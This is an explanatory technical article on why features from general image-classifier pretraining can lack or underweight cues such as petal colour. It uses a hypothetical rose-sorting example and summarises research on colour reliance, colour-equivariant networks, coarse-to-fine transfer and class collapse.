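# Missing and misleading cues in image classifiers: why features learned for general image tasks can fail on flowers

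## The rose problem: how a classifier can lack the cue a task needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "rose", "dog" or "car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer adjusts on labelled examples until most of the labels are right. People who need a classifier for a narrow job, such as sorting cut flowers or reading tissue slides, seldom have the million or more photographs that this training can take. They usually start with a network already trained on a large general collection and adapt it with the photographs they have. This works often enough to be standard practice, but it can fail if the general training did not lead the network to record the one property the narrow job depends on.

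Suppose a network has learnt to tell roses from dogs and cars. Petals, leaves and outline are enough for this, whether the rose is red or yellow. A plant nursery then adapts the network to separate a red variety of rose from a yellow one of the same shape. This is easy for a person, but the network may do badly because nothing in its earlier training depended on a rose's colour. The example is hypothetical, and the figures given for it later are invented.

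### From photograph to label

A network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, which include the colour of the rose. The first layer of the network computes weighted sums over small patches of the grid, so that a sum is large where the patch matches a simple pattern. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. Networks have from eight layers to more than a hundred. Just before the last step, the network has a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the image's *representation*. A *feature* is a property of the image that some of those numbers respond to, such as a colour, an outline or a texture.

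The final classification layer turns this list into a label. It holds one set of weights for each class, multiplies the numbers in the representation by those weights, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score of class } k = w_k \cdot \varphi(x) + b_k$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\varphi(x)$ its representation, $w_k$ the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

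During training, the computer compares the scores with the correct label and shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many images this strengthens some features and weakens others, a process called *feature selection*, although nobody selects the features by hand. The error depends only on the labels, so describing two photographs with the same label differently neither raises nor lowers it. When a network is trained on roses, dogs and cars, whether it keeps petal colour is therefore more or less a matter of chance.

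### Reusing a trained network

The first, general round of training is called *pretraining*, and reusing its result for another task is called *transfer*. The user replaces the old final layer, whose classes no longer apply, with a new one. In a *linear probe*, the user trains only the new layer and freezes the rest, so training can reweigh the numbers in the representation but cannot add new ones. In *fine-tuning*, the user also trains the older weights, so new features can form. Fine-tuning needs more labelled photographs because a large network can memorise a small collection.

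How well learned features transfer to a new task depends on the layer. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* using ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used for pretraining. They split the classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. The two lowest layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. The first layer responds to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour, as it does in nearly every network trained on natural photographs.

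Accuracy fell more clearly from the fourth layer upwards. Part of the fall came from separating neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other. When the team froze a network's lower layers and retrained the rest on the same classes, accuracy still dropped if the split was in the middle of the network, because the upper layers could not recover the fit alone. At the sixth and seventh layers, the main cause was that the features had specialised in the old classes. Copying seven of the eight layers and retraining only the last is effectively a linear probe, so the loss from specialisation is the kind to worry about with roses. Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss, and the fine-tuned networks beat networks trained on the target classes alone by 1.6% on average.

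Yosinski and colleagues also found that features carried over less well when one half of the data held man-made objects and the other natural ones. Although the networks were small by present standards, the pattern suggests where to look for the rose's colour. It certainly reaches the first layers, but we don't know whether much of it remains in the last ones.

### Roses in datasets and in gardens

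*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) was an early test of pretrained features on flowers, covering 102 kinds of flowers and 200 kinds of birds. *Deep Attributes from Context-Aware Regional Neural Codes* (2015) used such features on the flower task without fine-tuning and reported that the flowers had little overlap with the thousand pretraining classes.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists all 1,000 classes, and none of them is a rose. The only flowers are the daisy, an orchid called yellow lady's slipper and, if one counts a field crop, rapeseed. The nearest class is the rose hip, which is the fruit. Dogs have 118 classes. Roses probably appear in some photographs labelled "vase" or "greenhouse", but there the network has to recognise the vase or greenhouse, whatever flowers are in it.

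Oxford Flowers-102, a common test of flower recognition, does not pose the rose problem either. Nilsback and Zisserman introduced the collection in 2008 in *Automated flower classification over a large number of classes*, with 8,189 images in what they counted as 103 classes. The released version has 102, and the names in *102 Category Flower Dataset*, a software package's copy of the list, include only one "rose". (The list also has "lenten rose", a hellebore, and "desert-rose", a succulent shrub.) A classifier can therefore label every rose correctly without telling a red one from a yellow one. Whether colour helps varies from class to class. Nilsback and Zisserman's classifier, which used separate measures of colour, shape and texture, gave colour a fairly strong weight for the orange dahlia, but colour was of little use for the snapdragon, which comes in many colours.

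Sorting roses by colour is more a gardener's task than a botanist's. The *Guidelines for the Conduct of Tests for Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability* (2006) from UPOV, the international union that protects plant breeders' rights, list the flower's colour group among the characteristics examiners use to sort new rose varieties for comparison. Flower type and diameter are also on the list, so examiners rarely have to rely on colour alone. Under the guidelines, examiners should judge colour in artificial daylight, or at midday in a room without direct sun, with the petal on a white background. These conditions control the lighting and surroundings, which vary freely in ordinary photographs.

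Pairs close to the one in the example do exist. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated metabolome and transcriptome analysis of the anthocyanin biosynthetic pathway*, compared the light pink miniature rose Neptune King with Queen, its deep pink natural mutant. They studied the pigments and did not compare the shapes of the flowers, so the shapes probably match, but the paper does not establish this. Gardeners call such mutants sports, and *Tinkering with the C-Function* cites an estimate that they make up as much as 10% of cultivated rose varieties. That figure covers sports of every kind, including those that differ in shape, such as the pair in that paper, where one rose has over 100 petals and the other about 10.

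The distinction between variety and species is also imprecise. According to *In the name of the rose*, a review of rose research, the yellow of garden roses came from a few wild species such as *Rosa foetida*, and pink and purple from *Rosa rugosa*, so colour can carry some information about ancestry. *Metabolomic Analysis on the Petal of ‘Chen Xi’ Rose* notes that some roses change colour while they flower, which would make colour a poor guide even to the variety. The example assumes two varieties whose colours do not change.

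### Missing, underweighted or replaced

When the adapted classifier confuses the two roses, the cause may be in the representation or in the final layer. If the color feature is *missing*, the network computes nearly the same list of numbers for a red rose and a yellow one, and no choice of weights in the final layer can distinguish them. If the feature is *underweighted*, some numbers differ between red and yellow roses, but the final layer multiplies them by weights too small to affect the outcome.

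The classifier may also have *replaced* colour with something else that happens to go with the variety in the training photographs, such as the wall behind the plant. Researchers call such a feature spurious, though they define the word in different ways. It predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what the label means, so the link can break in other images. Petal colour is part of what the label means here, so it is a core feature. Replacement usually accompanies one of the other two faults, because the classifier relies on the wall when colour is absent or faint.

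If the classifier underweights colour, it may need only a new final layer trained on better photographs, whereas missing colour information requires fine-tuning or another network. A linear probe can help distinguish the two cases if the user trains it on photographs in which the background is not correlated with the variety. Otherwise the probe may learn the background too. If the probe then separates the roses in new photographs, the representation contains the colour. A failure is less conclusive, because the colour might still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or in an earlier layer.

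### The example in numbers

In this example, the two varieties are equally common and differ only in colour. The nursery has 1,000 training photographs, 500 of each variety. It grows most of its red roses along a brick wall and most of its yellow roses along a hedge, so 450 of the red rose photographs have the wall in the background and 50 have the hedge. Of the yellow rose photographs, 450 have the hedge and 50 have the wall.

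The best a classifier without colour can do on these photographs is to answer "red" for brick and "yellow" for hedge. It gets 450 + 450 = 900 of the 1,000 right, or 90%. If backgrounds are assigned at random, half the roses of each variety stand before the "wrong" one, and accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. If a second nursery reverses the arrangement, with 90% of its red roses before a hedge and 90% of its yellow ones before brick, accuracy is 10%. In general, the rule's accuracy equals the proportion of photographs that keep the original pairing of variety and background. A classifier that uses colour gets every photograph right in all three cases.

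If the nursery sets aside some of its own photographs as a test, it will measure about 90% accuracy and may well be satisfied. It will see the problem only if it measures each group separately, because the classifier gets none of the red roses in front of the hedge right. A classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst is called *worst-group accuracy*. Here it is 0%, although the average is 90%.

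A network that does record colour can produce the same scores. Suppose its representation holds just two numbers. The first is +1 for a brick background and −1 for a hedge. The second is +0.1 for a red rose and −0.1 for a yellow one. The final layer gives both numbers a weight of 1 and answers "red" when their sum is positive. A red rose in front of a hedge then scores 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the answer is "yellow". With the background weight at 1, colour can change the answer only if its own weight is above 10.

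| Classifier | Training photographs | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour missing, background used | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Colour faint, both weights 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Colour faint, colour weight 20, background weight 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are identical, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a feature is missing or underweighted, even with all three sets of photographs.

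Colour is always right and background is wrong one time in ten, so training would eventually find the better weights if it ran long enough with no restraint on their size. At first, though, each weight grows in proportion to how strongly its number goes with the label on average. That average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background and 0.1 for colour, so if both weights start at zero, the background weight grows eight times as fast. Practitioners commonly stop training early or penalise large weights, and both habits tend to favour whichever cue the representation carries most strongly.

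### What perfect invariance would rule out

The missing feature has an extreme form that allows a short proof. A representation is *invariant* to hue if it stays the same whenever two images differ only in hue. Take a photograph $x$ of a red rose and its twin $x'$, the same photograph with the petals turned yellow and nothing else altered. Perfect invariance means that $\varphi(x) = \varphi(x')$. Any classifier built on this representation computes its answer from $\varphi$ alone, by some rule $g$, and so

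$$g(\varphi(x)) = g(\varphi(x'))$$

The two roses get the same label, which is wrong for one of them, so accuracy on any collection of such pairs is exactly 50%. The proof holds for any $g$, whether it is a linear probe or another deep network, and for any number of training photographs. The only remedies are to change the representation, for instance by fine-tuning, or to bypass it by giving the classifier an earlier layer or the pixels themselves.

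Real networks do not meet the condition exactly. The colour blobs in the first layer pass hue into the network, and later layers would have to cancel it completely, which ordinary training on labels seldom requires. Colour helps to identify some ImageNet classes, such as the Granny Smith apple, the lemon and the red fox, so pretraining on ImageNet favours keeping some colour information in later layers, though not necessarily the colour of roses. Some pretraining methods do encourage invariance to colour by randomly altering the colours of training images and training the network to give the altered copies similar representations. But they typically shift all the hues in a photograph together and within limits, which leaves the difference in hue between petal and leaf largely intact.

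Hue is also only one part of colour. A yellow petal is usually lighter than a red one, even in a black-and-white photograph, so a representation that dropped hue but kept lightness could still separate many real pairs. It might also separate Neptune King and Queen, which are light pink and deep pink, because they probably differ more in depth of colour than in hue.

When a representation is only partly invariant to colour, the colour cue can be weak without being absent. Suppose that along one direction in the representation the red roses average $+\varepsilon$ and the yellow ones $-\varepsilon$, that individual photographs are normally distributed around these averages with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that nothing else separates the varieties. The best cut-off then sorts a fraction $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ of the photographs correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.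 This is about 98% if $\varepsilon$ is twice $\sigma$ and 84% if the two are equal. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, it is 54%, barely better than guessing, even though the representation still contains some colour information. More labelled photographs would help a linear probe find the right direction, but with the representation frozen they could not raise its accuracy above that 54%.

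## How much colour contributes to recognising flowers

Unlike the two invented roses, which differ only in colour, real flower species usually differ in several ways, so a classifier may be able to make up for lost colour with shape or texture. How well this works is easiest to see in older systems, because their designers built each measurement by hand and could leave colour out.

### Colour as one measurement among four

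Nilsback and Zisserman started with 17 species and 1,360 photographs in *A Visual Vocabulary for Flower Classification* (2006). They described each flower by its colour, shape and texture, weighted the three, and gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. This got about 72% of the flowers right, averaged over the species.

For the larger collection of 2008 they used a different classifier and four measurements. A program first cut the flower out of the photograph so that the classifier could not use the background. For the first measurement, it assigned every pixel of the flower to one of 1,000 typical colours and recorded the share of pixels in each, but not where on the flower the colours were. The other three measurements describe the directions of edges in small patches inside the flower, in patches along its outline, and across the flower as a whole,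 which captures how the petals are arranged. The patch measurements use only grey values.

To compare two photographs $i$ and $j$, the classifier adds up their similarities on the four measurements:

$$K(i,j) = \sum_f \beta_f \exp\left(-\mu_f\, \chi^2_f(i,j)\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_f$ is the distance between the photographs on measurement $f$, $\mu_f$ puts the distances on a common scale, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of the measurement. Training sets the weights separately for each kind of flower. The classifier learnt from 20 photographs of each kind. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

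| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour | 43.0% |
| Patches inside the flower | 55.1% |
| Patches along the outline | 32.0% |
| Overall arrangement | 49.6% |
| Inside patches and colour | 66.4% |
| Inside patches and arrangement | 66.4% |
| Inside patches, arrangement and colour | 71.8% |
| All four | 72.8% |

Colour alone identifies flowers more accurately than the outline, which changes as the petals bend and curl. How much colour adds depends on the classifier's other features. Adding it to patches from inside the flower raises accuracy by 11.3 points, the same gain as adding the arrangement, but adding it to the patches and arrangement together raises accuracy by only 5.4 points. Colour cannot distinguish a buttercup from a dandelion, since both are yellow, but it separates a sunflower from a daisy better than shape does.

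These figures probably understate colour's contribution a little. The program that cut out the flower relied partly on colour, starting from the typical colours of petals and greenery, so the outline and arrangement measurements depended on colour too. A system given only greyscale images would have had to find the flower without that information.

### Flowers in grey and in the wrong colours

A neural network learns its own features, so it has no separate colour measurement to switch off. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) therefore changed the colours in the test photographs. They trained convolutional networks (the standard type of image network at the time, which slides small filters across the picture) on photographs in normal colours, then tested them on three versions of new photographs: the originals, greyscale copies,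 and copies with the colour channels switched. Switching the channels turns a red flower with green leaves into a blue flower with red leaves. Both changes preserve shapes and textures.

The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on images with normal, grey and switched colours, in that order. "From scratch" means without pretraining, and the fine-tuned networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

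| Image set | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford flowers, 102 kinds | 92.0 / 16.9 / 9.7% | 97.4 / 64.8 / 56.3% |
| Birds, 200 species | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0% | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6% |
| Cats and dogs, 37 breeds | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8% | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 general classes | 59.1 / 29.9 / 22.9% | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.5% |
| STL-10, ten general classes | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5% | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5% |

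Without pretraining, the flower network loses more than four fifths of its accuracy when colour is removed, while the STL-10 network, which classifies images of things such as aeroplanes and cats, loses less than a tenth. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, or that networks, like people, may rely on colour more for natural objects than for man-made ones. Their data cannot separate these explanations. The image sets also differ in resolution, and CIFAR-100's images, at 32 by 32 pixels, show little shape. The type of network made less difference. Three other convolutional designs, including one limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, showed much the same pattern.

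Pretraining on ImageNet raised the flower network's accuracy on grey photographs from 16.9% to 64.8%. It evidently supplied shape and texture features that the network would not have learned from flower photographs alone. Relying on these features helps with the Oxford flowers but causes trouble with the two roses.

The team then fine-tuned with *colour jitter*, random changes to the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of the training photographs. (Altering training images at random is called *augmentation*.) Accuracy on grey flowers rose to 78.8%, and accuracy on normal ones stayed at 97.5%. In a last variant, they also switched channels at random during a first round of fine-tuning, then ran a second round on normal photographs. That network correctly labelled 97.2% of the normal flowers, 85.4% of the grey ones and 96.2% of those in switched colours. The last figure is somewhat inflated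 because the network had trained on switched channels, but evidently a network can recognise nearly all of these flowers in the wrong colours with almost no loss of accuracy on the right ones. For birds, accuracy on normal photographs fell to 71.5%, about six points below plain fine-tuning.

### Relying on colour and needing it

I think the fall from 92.0% to 16.9% measures how much a network relies on colour after training in which colour was always available, not how much colour is needed to recognise flowers. Measuring that need requires training a network without colour and seeing how well it does.

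*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) compares networks trained and tested on grey images with networks trained in colour on six image sets, including CIFAR-100, STL-10, cars and pets. The grey-image networks scored within about one point of the colour ones, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. For the Oxford flowers, *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on grey photographs did about as well as one trained with colour jitter, which scored 68%. A network trained on normal colours without jitter scored 67%.

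So a network may depend almost entirely on colour for a task it could have learnt about equally well without it. Nilsback and Zisserman's table supports this, since adding colour to the best pair of other measurements gains only about five points. The Oxford flowers can mostly be told apart by shape and texture, but networks learn to rely on colour because it is available and easy to use. These findings do not extend to two roses of the same shape, where colour may be needed to tell them apart.

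### Why a useful colour can mislead

Heavy reliance on colour would matter less if the recorded colour of a flower were fixed. But a camera records light that has bounced off the petal, and to a fair approximation

$$p_c = \ell_c \, r_c$$

where $c$ is red, green or blue, $\ell_c$ is the strength of the light in that channel, $r_c$ the fraction the petal reflects, and $p_c$ the number in the photograph. The network receives only the product. Take a white petal that reflects 90% in every channel, in evening light with strengths 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Its pixels read 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45. A pale orange petal that reflects 90%, 72% and 45% gives the same three numbers in white light. (The figures are invented.) Nothing in the pixel itself tells the two apart, although the colour of the leaves around it might.

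A flower's apparent colour can change with the lighting and background, so rose examiners fix both. Nilsback and Zisserman could not do this with photographs from the web. They described colour by hue, saturation and brightness, partly because that description is less sensitive to weather and time of day. Some species also come in many colours. If the training photographs show mostly one of them, a network may fail on the others, just as a network that has seen mostly red cars may struggle with the same car in blue.

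A designer can deal with this by making the network invariant to colour, but then the network can't use colour at all, with the consequences proved for the roses. Lengyel and colleagues looked for a method between full dependence on colour and full invariance to it.

### The same filter in several hues

Their *colour-equivariant* network keeps track of hue and shares what it learns about shape across hues. Write $T$ for a fixed turn of the colour circle, applied to a whole image. A representation is *equivariant* to the turn if

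$$\varphi(Tx) = T'\varphi(x)$$

so that turning the hue changes the representation in a known, regular way $T'$. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ does nothing.

An ordinary first-layer filter is a small grid of weights for red, green and blue. The equivariant network applies each filter three times, with its hue rotated by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A filter that responds to the edge of a red petal therefore has copies that respond to the same edge in green and in blue. Rotating the image's hue has the same effect as rotating the filter's hue the other way, so a 120-degree rotation of the image's hue only changes the order of the three outputs. Later layers preserve this order. A rotation of 120 degrees takes $(R, G, B)$ to $(B, R, G)$, and a second one gives $(G, B, R)$, which is the channel switch that Singh and colleagues used.

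An experiment with handwritten digits comes close to the rose problem. The digits were red, green or blue, and each combination of digit and colour was a class, making 30 in all. The training set had only 1,514 images, spread very unevenly, so a digit might be common in one colour and rare in another. The equivariant network got 91.4% right and an ordinary one 71.6%, with the largest gains in the rare classes, where it could use shapes it had learnt in other colours. Pooling the three outputs into one at the end, which discards the information about which copy of the filter responded, reduced accuracy to 29.4%, slightly below the 33% expected from a network that reads every digit correctly and guesses the colour.

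In a companion experiment, the label was the digit alone, and colour was only a hint. Each of the ten digits had a typical hue, 36 degrees from its neighbours on the colour circle, and the hue of individual images varied around it. The network that kept hue did better than the pooled one until the standard deviation of this variation reached about 48 degrees. Beyond that, colour varied so much within each digit that it was mostly noise, and discarding it helped.

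### Results on the Oxford flowers

Lengyel and colleagues trained 18-layer networks from scratch to classify flowers, then tested them on normal photographs and on copies with the hue rotated by various angles, up to 180 degrees in either direction. For comparison, they included a colour-invariant network from earlier work.

| Network | Normal | Hue turned (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% |
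| Colour-equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| Colour-invariant | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Colour-equivariant, with jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Colour-invariant, with jitter | 75.1% | 75.7% |

(The ordinary network's 66.8% is far below the 92.0% in Singh and colleagues' test, probably because they trained on an unusually large share of the collection, 6,149 photographs, and tested on the remaining 2,040.)

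The equivariant design alone brings a small gain on normal flowers and a large one on flowers with rotated hues. The 33.3% is an average over very uneven results. Accuracy peaks at rotations of 0 and 120 degrees, where the copies of the filter match, and drops in between. Jitter raises accuracy between the peaks. The peaks at 120 degrees also show that the flower network retains less about hue than "equivariant" suggests, because it pools the three outputs at the end, like the digit network that could not name colours. It should still register the colour of the petals relative to the leaves, since rotating all the hues together does not change that.

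I don't think these results show that flower recognition needs hue. With jitter, the colour-invariant network is slightly ahead on both tests. The equivariant network has the best score on normal photographs, 78.1%, when trained with a different augmentation method called AugMix. The ordinary network scores 75.5% with AugMix, but there is no AugMix figure for the invariant network, so the comparison is incomplete.

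The test with turned hues also changes colours more than ordinary photography is likely to. Evening light makes a white petal look orange, but it does not make leaves purple. The 13.4% result shows how strongly the ordinary network depends on hue, but it is little help in predicting how well the network would recognise flowers photographed at dusk.

### Later versions

Rotating a filter's colours by angles other than multiples of 120 degrees can produce values outside the permitted range. The program then has to clip them, which makes the equivariance approximate. Yang and colleagues avoided this by rotating the hue of the image instead of the filter. With four hues, their network got 79.6% on cars and 72.6% on pets, against 74.6% and 68.5% for an ordinary network, but it was about two points worse on STL-10. They also extended the method to saturation and lightness, but shifting these again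 involved clipping because they have minimum and maximum values, unlike hue, which is circular.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, removed that approximation by mapping the saturation and lightness scales onto circles. This matters for photographs because real lighting changes lightness and saturation more than hue. Neither paper's main experiments include the Oxford flowers, so it is unclear whether the improvements help there.

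*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that for any kind of equivariance, the designer chooses the transformation in advance, and the method is strongest where that choice matches the changes that occur. In the 2026 pet experiments, when the researchers lowered the lightness of the test photographs, an ordinary network got 19% right and their best network, built for shifts in saturation and lightness, got 37%. On unaltered photographs, however, the best network did worse than the ordinary one, getting 60% right compared with 68%.

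## Training on broad labels and then asking for narrow distinctions

A colour-equivariant network retains hue information by design. The features an ordinary network retains depend largely on its training labels, which are often broader than the distinctions a user needs later. Researchers call it *coarse-to-fine transfer* when a network trains on a label such as "dog" and must later identify the breed. The two roses are an example, since a single label covers both.

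### How labels strengthen some features

Most classifiers learn by reducing *softmax cross-entropy*. This measure of error turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and penalises a low probability for the correct class. For a single photograph, the error falls fastest if the representation moves in the direction

$$\sum_k (t_k - p_k)\, w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability for class $k$, $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a rose a probability of 0.7 for "rose", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car". The direction is then 0.3 times the rose weights, minus 0.2 times the dog weights, minus 0.1 times the car weights. It is the same for a red rose and a yellow one with these probabilities.

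Training may even move red and yellow roses closer together. If yellow roses score slightly lower on "rose" than red ones, their error is larger, so training corrects them more strongly and closes the gap. *Weight decay*, the usual penalty on large weights, also shrinks any weight that does not help to reduce the error. The colour signal grows stronger only if it helps to predict the labels, for instance by separating red roses from dogs, few of which are red.

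### Shapes, textures and colours that vary independently

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how much training weakens features the task doesn't need, using images in which they controlled every feature. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random angle and position. They made 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. Any of the three features could serve as the label, and the other two carried no information about it.

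The researchers trained an eight-layer network (AlexNet) and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) to classify images by shape, texture or colour. Each training set had 3,430 images and used seven values of each feature. The test images showed the same seven values of the labelled feature but included values of the other features that were absent from the training set. A network trained on colour, for example, was tested on the same colours in new shapes. The researchers then froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers to identify all three features, including the two it had not been trained to classify. Guessing among seven values would be right 14.3% of the time.

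They also ran the probes on untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture, and the probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. A second set of images showed large letters built from small copies of another letter. The probes read both letters from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network therefore already carries a good deal of information about an image, and training changes how strongly it represents each feature.

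Training made the labelled feature easier to decode wherever decoding was not already perfect. The other two features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although the probes still did better than chance. In AlexNet, these two features were hardest to decode from the last layers, which are normally used for transfer. Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations by checking whether two networks treated the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained on one feature resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another feature.

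This suggests that training on outlines would weaken the classifier's information about the roses' colour without erasing it. However, the drawn images are simple, each with one object in one colour and a single labelled feature.

### Two cues that both give the right answer

In natural photographs, several features often go with the same label. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this by pairing each shape with one colour, so that either feature identified the class perfectly. After training, the probes could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well. In two of the three layers they tested, shape was even harder to read than before training, although it had predicted every label. When shape and texture were paired instead, shape was easier to read. In both pairings, the feature that was easier to read after training was also easier to read in the untrained networks, so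 the feature with the initial advantage gained more from training.

They also tried weaker pairings, where one feature always gave the label and another matched it in only some images. The partly matching feature weakened by about the same amount at nearly every level of agreement. It became slightly easier to read than in an untrained network only when the match reached 90%.

A further experiment used lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images, and included cases where the easier feature was less reliable than the harder one. Half of each list carried the easy feature, which a weighted sum could detect. The other half carried the hard feature, which depended on whether digits matched and which no weighted sum can detect. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy one between 50% and 100%. The network relied more on the easy feature even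 when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

The hard feature then became difficult to decode from the last hidden layer. Small neural networks trained as probes on 2,048 examples did only slightly better than linear probes, according to the supplement to *What shapes feature representations?*, so the feature was not merely stored in a form that a linear probe misses. Individual digits could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to did not predict the label, so the network had kept information about the digits but not about how they combined to form the feature.

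These results are also relevant to the nursery's photographs. An untrained network would probably learn to use petal colour more easily than the wall behind the plant, but pretraining can make the wall the easier cue if the pretrained features represent colour only weakly.

### How much detail survives coarse labels

On real photographs, training on broad labels can erase surprisingly little fine detail, even though the drawn images make such a loss plausible. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) kept all of ImageNet's training photographs but merged its 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Of the 127, 65 were original classes left unchanged, and the other 62 combined the remaining 935, about 15 each.

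They trained AlexNet on each set of labels and fine-tuned it on two other tasks: finding 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL photographs, scored by mean average precision, and naming 397 kinds of scene in the SUN collection, scored by accuracy.

| Pretraining | PASCAL objects | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Pretraining with coarse labels kept roughly four fifths of the benefit of pretraining on both tasks. But neither task requires distinguishing breeds or species, and fine-tuning may have restored some of the detail lost by using coarse labels.

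Huh and colleagues tested the representation more directly, without further training. For each photograph from a merged class, they found the most similar photograph in the representation and checked whether it belonged to the same original class. A network trained only on the broad label for monkeys might, for example, place a macaque next to other macaques. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the original classes.

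Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020), in *Grafit*, repeated the test with ResNet-50 and the same 127 classes and found a larger drop in accuracy. Nearest neighbours identified the original class for 54.7% of the photographs after training on the 127 coarse classes, compared with 78.0% after training on all 1,000. The drop may have been larger because they trained for 600 passes through the photographs with modern settings, and a network that fits its labels more closely may discard more of the information the labels don't require.

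When Touvron and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier using the 1,000 fine labels, the gap nearly closed, to 78.1% against 79.3%. Their description suggests that they left the rest of the network frozen. If so, the representation had kept nearly all the detail needed for the original classes, but too weakly for nearest neighbours to use. If the other layers changed too, the result shows only that the network could relearn the detail.

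A nearest-neighbour test and a linear probe can disagree about the same representation. Suppose a red and a yellow rose variety differ by 0.2 along one direction of the representation, with very little variation within each variety, while ten other directions vary with pose and lighting, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared distance between a red and a yellow rose then averages about 5 from pose and lighting and 0.04 from colour, so the nearest neighbour of a red rose is almost as likely to be yellow as red. A linear probe can still separate the varieties perfectly by using only the colour direction.

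### Class collapse

In *class collapse*, a network maps all members of a labelled class to nearly the same point. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with dogs and cats that may or may not be fluffy. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the animal and one for its coat, and training uses only the labels "dog" and "cat".

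| Animal | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Fluffy dog | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Smooth dog | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Fluffy cat | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Smooth cat | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Xue and colleagues define exact class collapse as when no linear classifier can predict the subclass of new images better than chance. After such a collapse, a classifier can still tell every dog from every cat, but it can only guess what kind of coat an animal has. A network that collapsed "rose" in this way would lose the difference between red and yellow roses as completely as a network perfectly invariant to hue.

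They studied *supervised contrastive learning*, which compares pairs of images instead of scoring classes. In the version they analysed, training minimises

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right]$$

where $f$ is the representation, $x$ and $x^+$ have the same label, and $x^-$ is any image in the training set. The first term draws images of a class together, and the second spreads the images out overall. Xue and colleagues proved, for a linear model, that every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all the training images of a class the same representation.

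Even when the subclasses of the training images collapse, those of new images may not. Some of the solutions with the lowest loss still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly, although the one with the smallest weights does not separate them at all. The loss alone therefore does not determine whether collapse occurs. Xue and colleagues conjecture that the usual training methods lead to collapse because they tend to find simple solutions.

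They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, using only the group labels. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 classes rose over the first 200 passes through the data, with some classes reaching about 80%. It then fell, ending at 26.1%, while accuracy on the groups kept rising. A classifier that always knew the group and guessed among its five classes would get 20%, so the network retained little of the information that separates classes within a group.

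Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with cross-entropy on the same 20 labels, reached 71.8% accuracy on the 100 classes using nearest neighbours. The two teams used different networks and settings as well as different losses, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. Still, networks trained on the same broad labels can retain very different amounts of detail.

### Higher ImageNet accuracy and weaker features

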